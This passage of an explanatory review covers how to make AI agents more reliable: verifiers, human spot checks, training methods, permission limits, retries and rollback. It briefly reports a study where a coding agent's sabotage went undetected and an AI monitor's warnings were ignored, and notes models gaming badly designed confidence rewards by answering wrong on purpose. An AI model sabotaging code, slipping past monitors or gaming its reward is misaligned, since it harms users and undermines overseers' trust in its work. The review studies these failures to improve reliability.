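Supporters of automatic verifiers reply that people needn't do most of this checking. A failed test or a disagreement between two agents can also help people choose which tasks to check, so they don't have to rely on the agent's own confidence. Suppose a program finds 90 of the 100 failures in the earlier example, rejects no good work and sends those 90 back to the agents. The 910 tasks it accepts would include 10 failures, compared with the 80 left after 200 random human checks.

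This is a strong reply wherever such a program exists, and it raises the limit on agents because c can fall. But the person still faces Bainbridge's problem. Only one accepted task in 91 is wrong, and each wrong one has already passed a check, like the silent defects that most programmers missed. If she checked 200 accepted tasks at random, about two would be wrong.

A verifier may also need the power to block an action. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

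Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and leave irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones to people. They would also cap each reviewer's load and pause less important agents when the queue exceeds that cap, which directly enforces the limit on N.

Programs can take over more of some kinds of work than others. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for models that grade each step of a task comes mainly from mathematics and code, and the case for having agents debate in front of a human judge is still mostly theoretical. Some requirements are also known only to the user. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a cookery site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that five was probably enough. Others changed what they wanted after seeing the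 first results, so a program that checked the results against the original request would have tested for the wrong thing.

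## Ways to make a single agent more reliable

Developers can make an agent more reliable by training it differently, restricting what it can do, checking its work or managing its runs better. Most studies of these methods report how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt, but few report whether it succeeds on every attempt, which matters more to a multi-agent system that depends on it.

### Training on tasks with checkable outcomes

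In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the successful ones. The score is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, which suits tasks such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, the training usually raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. It can also lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because the model stops trying unlikely approaches that occasionally work.

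A higher pass@1 doesn't guarantee a higher pass^k. When each success earns the same reward, raising the success rate on one task from 0% to 50% adds as much reward as raising it on another from 50% to 100%. But pass^5 rises by only 3 percentage points on the first task, compared with 97 on the second.

Training can lower pass^k while raising the average success rate. Suppose an agent always solves task A and never solves task B. If training raises its success rate on B to 50% but lowers its rate on A to 80%, the average rises from 50% to 65%, while pass^5 falls from 50% to about 18%.

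Some developers reward a model when at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves, and that learning from those can make it worse at the rest. Its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) may then fall, so this method is poorly suited to an agent that gets only one try.

Agents could become much more reliable by consistently solving the problems they already solve some of the time. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) sampled ten plans per problem from a robot-planning model before any reinforcement learning. On one test set, all ten plans were valid for 61% of the problems, only some were valid for 36%, and none were valid for 3%. About four-fifths of the invalid plans were for problems the model solved in at least one of its ten attempts.

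*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what training changes within a run by comparing the next actions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in identical situations before and after training. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling through holes.

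The trained model did better than the untrained one after a mistake. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, its next action was better in about two-thirds of cases on both tasks. From those points, it completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Its advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when it had only a few turns.

So this training mostly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which helps little with actions it can't undo, such as cancelling an airline ticket. Zhu and colleagues report that varying the turn limit during training improved results at every limit and reduced the damage to individual steps.

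Developers can also train a model to imitate recorded runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer portions of completed runs helped an agent solve more tasks, and do so more consistently, up to a moderate length. Beyond that, longer portions took more resources but barely improved reliability.

### Training for consistency, confidence and recovery

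*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents to behave the same way on repeated runs without knowing the right answer. The researchers ran an agent several times from the same starting point and had a language model compare the actions in pairs. A pair scored 0 if the actions were equivalent, 1 if they contradicted each other and 0.5 otherwise. A small network learned to predict the total disagreement over the rest of a run, and training rewarded the agent for keeping that prediction low.

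The agents' progress on tasks varied less, relative to its average, in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. But the agents became only slightly more dependable at completing tasks. On one benchmark, pass^3 rose from 20.0% to 21.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model and stayed at 28.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On τ²-bench, the larger model's pass^3 rose from 0.6% to 3.0%, while ordinary training on expert demonstrations raised it to 7.1%.

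On one task, training for consistency made the larger model fail more consistently, cutting its average progress from 38% to 13%. The main tests used only eight tasks per benchmark. Some reported pass^3 scores are higher than the matching pass@1 scores, which is impossible on the same tasks, so the two must come from different sets.

Another kind of consistency is choosing the right tool even when its name or position in the list changes. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) replaced tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01", so the model had to read the descriptions. They then showed it two versions of each tool list and penalised it for choosing differently between equivalent tools.

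For one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy under unfamiliar changes rose from 40.6% to 56.1%. Hiding the names added 8.9 points, training on varied lists added 4.7, and the consistency penalty added only 1.9. The penalty also requires extra attempts during training and doesn't improve the details the agent puts in its calls. In conversations on τ²-bench, a newer model's score fell less when the tools changed if it was trained this way, but the model still scored higher with ordinary training under every condition.

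Training can also make an agent's confidence more informative. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't encourage a model to express doubt, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, making the reward 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

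If an answer has probability p of being right, the model's average reward is highest, at p², when it reports a confidence of q = p. The reward therefore favors choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting confidence accurately.

Some penalties can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. With the logarithmic penalty common in forecasting, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit some badly designed rewards on real datasets.

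On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the Brier penalty cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. Discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which would let the reviewer described earlier, who can check 200 of 1,000 tasks, catch about twice as many failures. This makes the model safer to rely on even though it is no more accurate. But Damani and colleagues tested only question answering, and good confidence estimates may be harder to achieve for an agent that has to judge a long series of actions.

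Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, trained models to recover from failed tool calls. They took a model's own failed call, added a realistic error message, and had the model try several ways to continue. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multi-turn tool test rose from 42.75% to 46.75%, mostly because its error recovery rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. The method still beat ordinary training when both used the same number of training updates. The paper reports only single-attempt scores on τ-bench, so it is unclear whether pass^k improved.

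### Restricting what the agent can do

A harness can reject a tool call that names a nonexistent tool, leaves out a required argument or puts text where a number belongs. This check adds almost no overhead and stops every such call, but it doesn't catch wrong values that look plausible.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage its mistakes can do. If an agent's database account can't delete records, the agent can't delete them however badly it reasons. But the developer has to know in advance which actions the job requires, and an agent with too few permissions will fail at legitimate work.

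Removing randomness doesn't reliably make an agent repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate an ordinary computer desktop. With random choice turned off, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Small differences on the screen could still change the course of a run. Reusing one plan on every run did not consistently help either.

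*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) restricts tool calls much further, with agents that never write text. The name comes from the psychological term for fast, single-step judgment. An ordinary program turns each tool call into a series of multiple-choice questions, and a "decision model" assigns a probability to every option. The model first picks a tool, or none. The program then collects possible values from the user's request and the tool's documentation, and the model chooses which value goes where. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it.

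The agents made 10,888 calls without inventing an argument, while 5.5% to 19.7% of the calls by comparable language-model agents contained at least one invented argument. The agents' design prevents such errors because the decision model can choose only from the options it receives. Many of the arguments the language models invented were settings the user hadn't specified, and some of these may have been harmless.

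The best System 1 agent handled 93.9% of 1,952 biomedical requests entirely correctly, compared with 91.3% for the best language-model agent. On the same hardware and software, it also produces the same call every time it receives the same request, so it repeats its mistakes as well.

Tzanis and Klontzas also report that System 1 agents behaved correctly on 86% to 94% of requests with a missing value, while language-model agents did so on at most 6%. This comparison is unfair, because a language-model agent that asked the user for the value would have been marked wrong for not making a call. Still, the most accurate language-model agent made up the missing value 28% of the time.

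These agents can't write an email or a program, or work out a value that requires reasoning. At the airline desk, for example, a System 1 agent can't enter the number of bags a customer must pay for unless that number appears in the request or an earlier result, or someone has written a rule to calculate it. The agents can also put a real value in the wrong place. In tests, they accepted 5.5% to 13% of requests that no tool could fulfil. The tests scored one call per request and compared the agents only with open models running on a single graphics card, so they provide little evidence about long tasks or the strongest agents.

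### Checking by programs and by the model itself

A test, a mathematical solver or a formal planner can check an agent's work against rules that don't depend on the model's judgment. These checks catch failures that someone can define in advance, and the main work is writing the definition. Checking makes an agent more reliable only if a rejection leads to something useful, such as another attempt.

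Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured this on desktop tasks by letting agents retry up to five times. The table shows pass^3, where one run is an attempt plus its retries.

| Help given to the agent | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions before it starts | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Retries, told only that it failed | 56% | 67% | 50% |
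| Retries, told what was wrong | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Reliability improved along with average accuracy. But the feedback used the benchmark's own scoring, which real users don't have, so the results show what an almost perfect verifier could achieve.

A model can review its own work without a separate verifier, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their answers in the running-total task, but this did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones.

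Self-review works better when the model looks for new evidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent had lost track of a file after moving between folders. The untrained model kept repeating an invalid command, and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning invented an option that the command didn't have. The model trained for recovery searched for the file before trying again.

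Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also had a model review several past runs of a task, knowing which had succeeded, and write a plan for the next ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and recovered only to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that the reviewer missed changes Claude had made through code instead of on the screen. A review can make an agent worse if the reviewer doesn't see what the agent did.

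### How much one verifier helps

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results and 10% are wrong. A verifier rejects 80% of the wrong results but also 5% of the correct ones. It accepts 855 of the 900 correct results and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so 20 of the 875 accepted results, or about 2.3%, are wrong.

Running a second check on the accepted results helps only if it can catch what the first one missed.

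| Checks | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Two, with identical errors | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Two, with the same misses but new false alarms | 812 | 20 | 2.4% |

If the verifier misses the same cases every time, a second check removes none of the 20 wrong results. It can also reject more correct results, which slightly raises the error rate among those accepted.

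The agent also has to redo the 125 results that the first check rejected. If every new attempt has the same 10% chance of being wrong, about 2.3% of accepted results are wrong however many rounds it takes, and the agent averages only 1.14 attempts per task. When a job requires five such agents to all succeed, they would complete it 89% of the time, compared with 59% without the check and about 98% with two independent checks.

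Retries can undo this benefit if the agent fails on the same 100 tasks every time. If the verifier's misses are random, each retry gives a wrong result another 20% chance of being accepted. One retry raises the number of wrong results accepted from 20 to 36, and unlimited retries eventually let through all 100. If the verifier always misses the same cases and the agent keeps giving the same wrong answers, the number stays at 20, but the other 80 tasks never finish. Developers should cap the number of retries and send unfinished tasks to a person or a different agent.

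### Clearing errors from the record

Mistakes left in the conversation can lead to new ones, so an agent may be more reliable if its harness removes them. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced this effect in models that don't reason before answering. They also saw errors lead to further errors on more realistic agent tests, including web shopping.

But a record of failure can also stop an agent from trying the same thing again. In one case in *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the record of a failure with a summary. The summary was a poor substitute early in the run but saved money later, so a fixed rule for clearing the record would have been wrong at one point or the other.

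Agents can waste effort when they accidentally lose the record of their earlier work. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a mismatch in the settings. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

A harness can instead keep a short list of what the agent has tried and discard bulky or useless tool results. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a system to do this for web searches. With that system, agents using one model, Kimi, made fewer near-identical searches and ran out of turns much less often.

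### Going back and trying again

Editing the conversation doesn't undo the agent's actions, so *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) restores the software itself to an earlier saved state, or checkpoint. It keeps a summary of what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt, and the agent doesn't have to restart the whole task.

The harness has to decide when to roll back, how far, and what to remember. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), it keeps lessons from the failed attempt but leaves out the agent's description of the current state, which the rollback makes out of date. For example, if the agent deleted a file before the rollback, a note that the file is missing would now be false.

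Going back to an earlier state works only for changes that the developer can reverse, and it is harder in a team of agents. In the homework example, a harness could restore the gradebook after one agent entered a wrong score, but it couldn't take back the emails that another agent had already sent to students.

Developers can make some actions safe to repeat. An agent can attach a unique label to each payment and reuse it when retrying. If the payment service recognises the label, it returns the original result without charging the customer again. This prevents duplicate payments after a lost reply, but not a payment of the wrong amount.

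### Stopping to ask

An agent that lacks information can do better by asking for it than by retrying. In the desktop tests, clearer instructions alone raised GPT-5's pass^3 slightly more than did retries in which the agent learned only that it had failed. Kimi gained much more from retries than from clearer instructions, so unclear instructions were not the main cause of every model's failures.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions using the benchmark's scoring program, and the simulated user also knew what the program would accept. Real users may take hours to reply, and each question takes time from someone who may be supervising several agents. An agent should therefore ask only about choices that would change the result, and ask before it does anything it can't undo.
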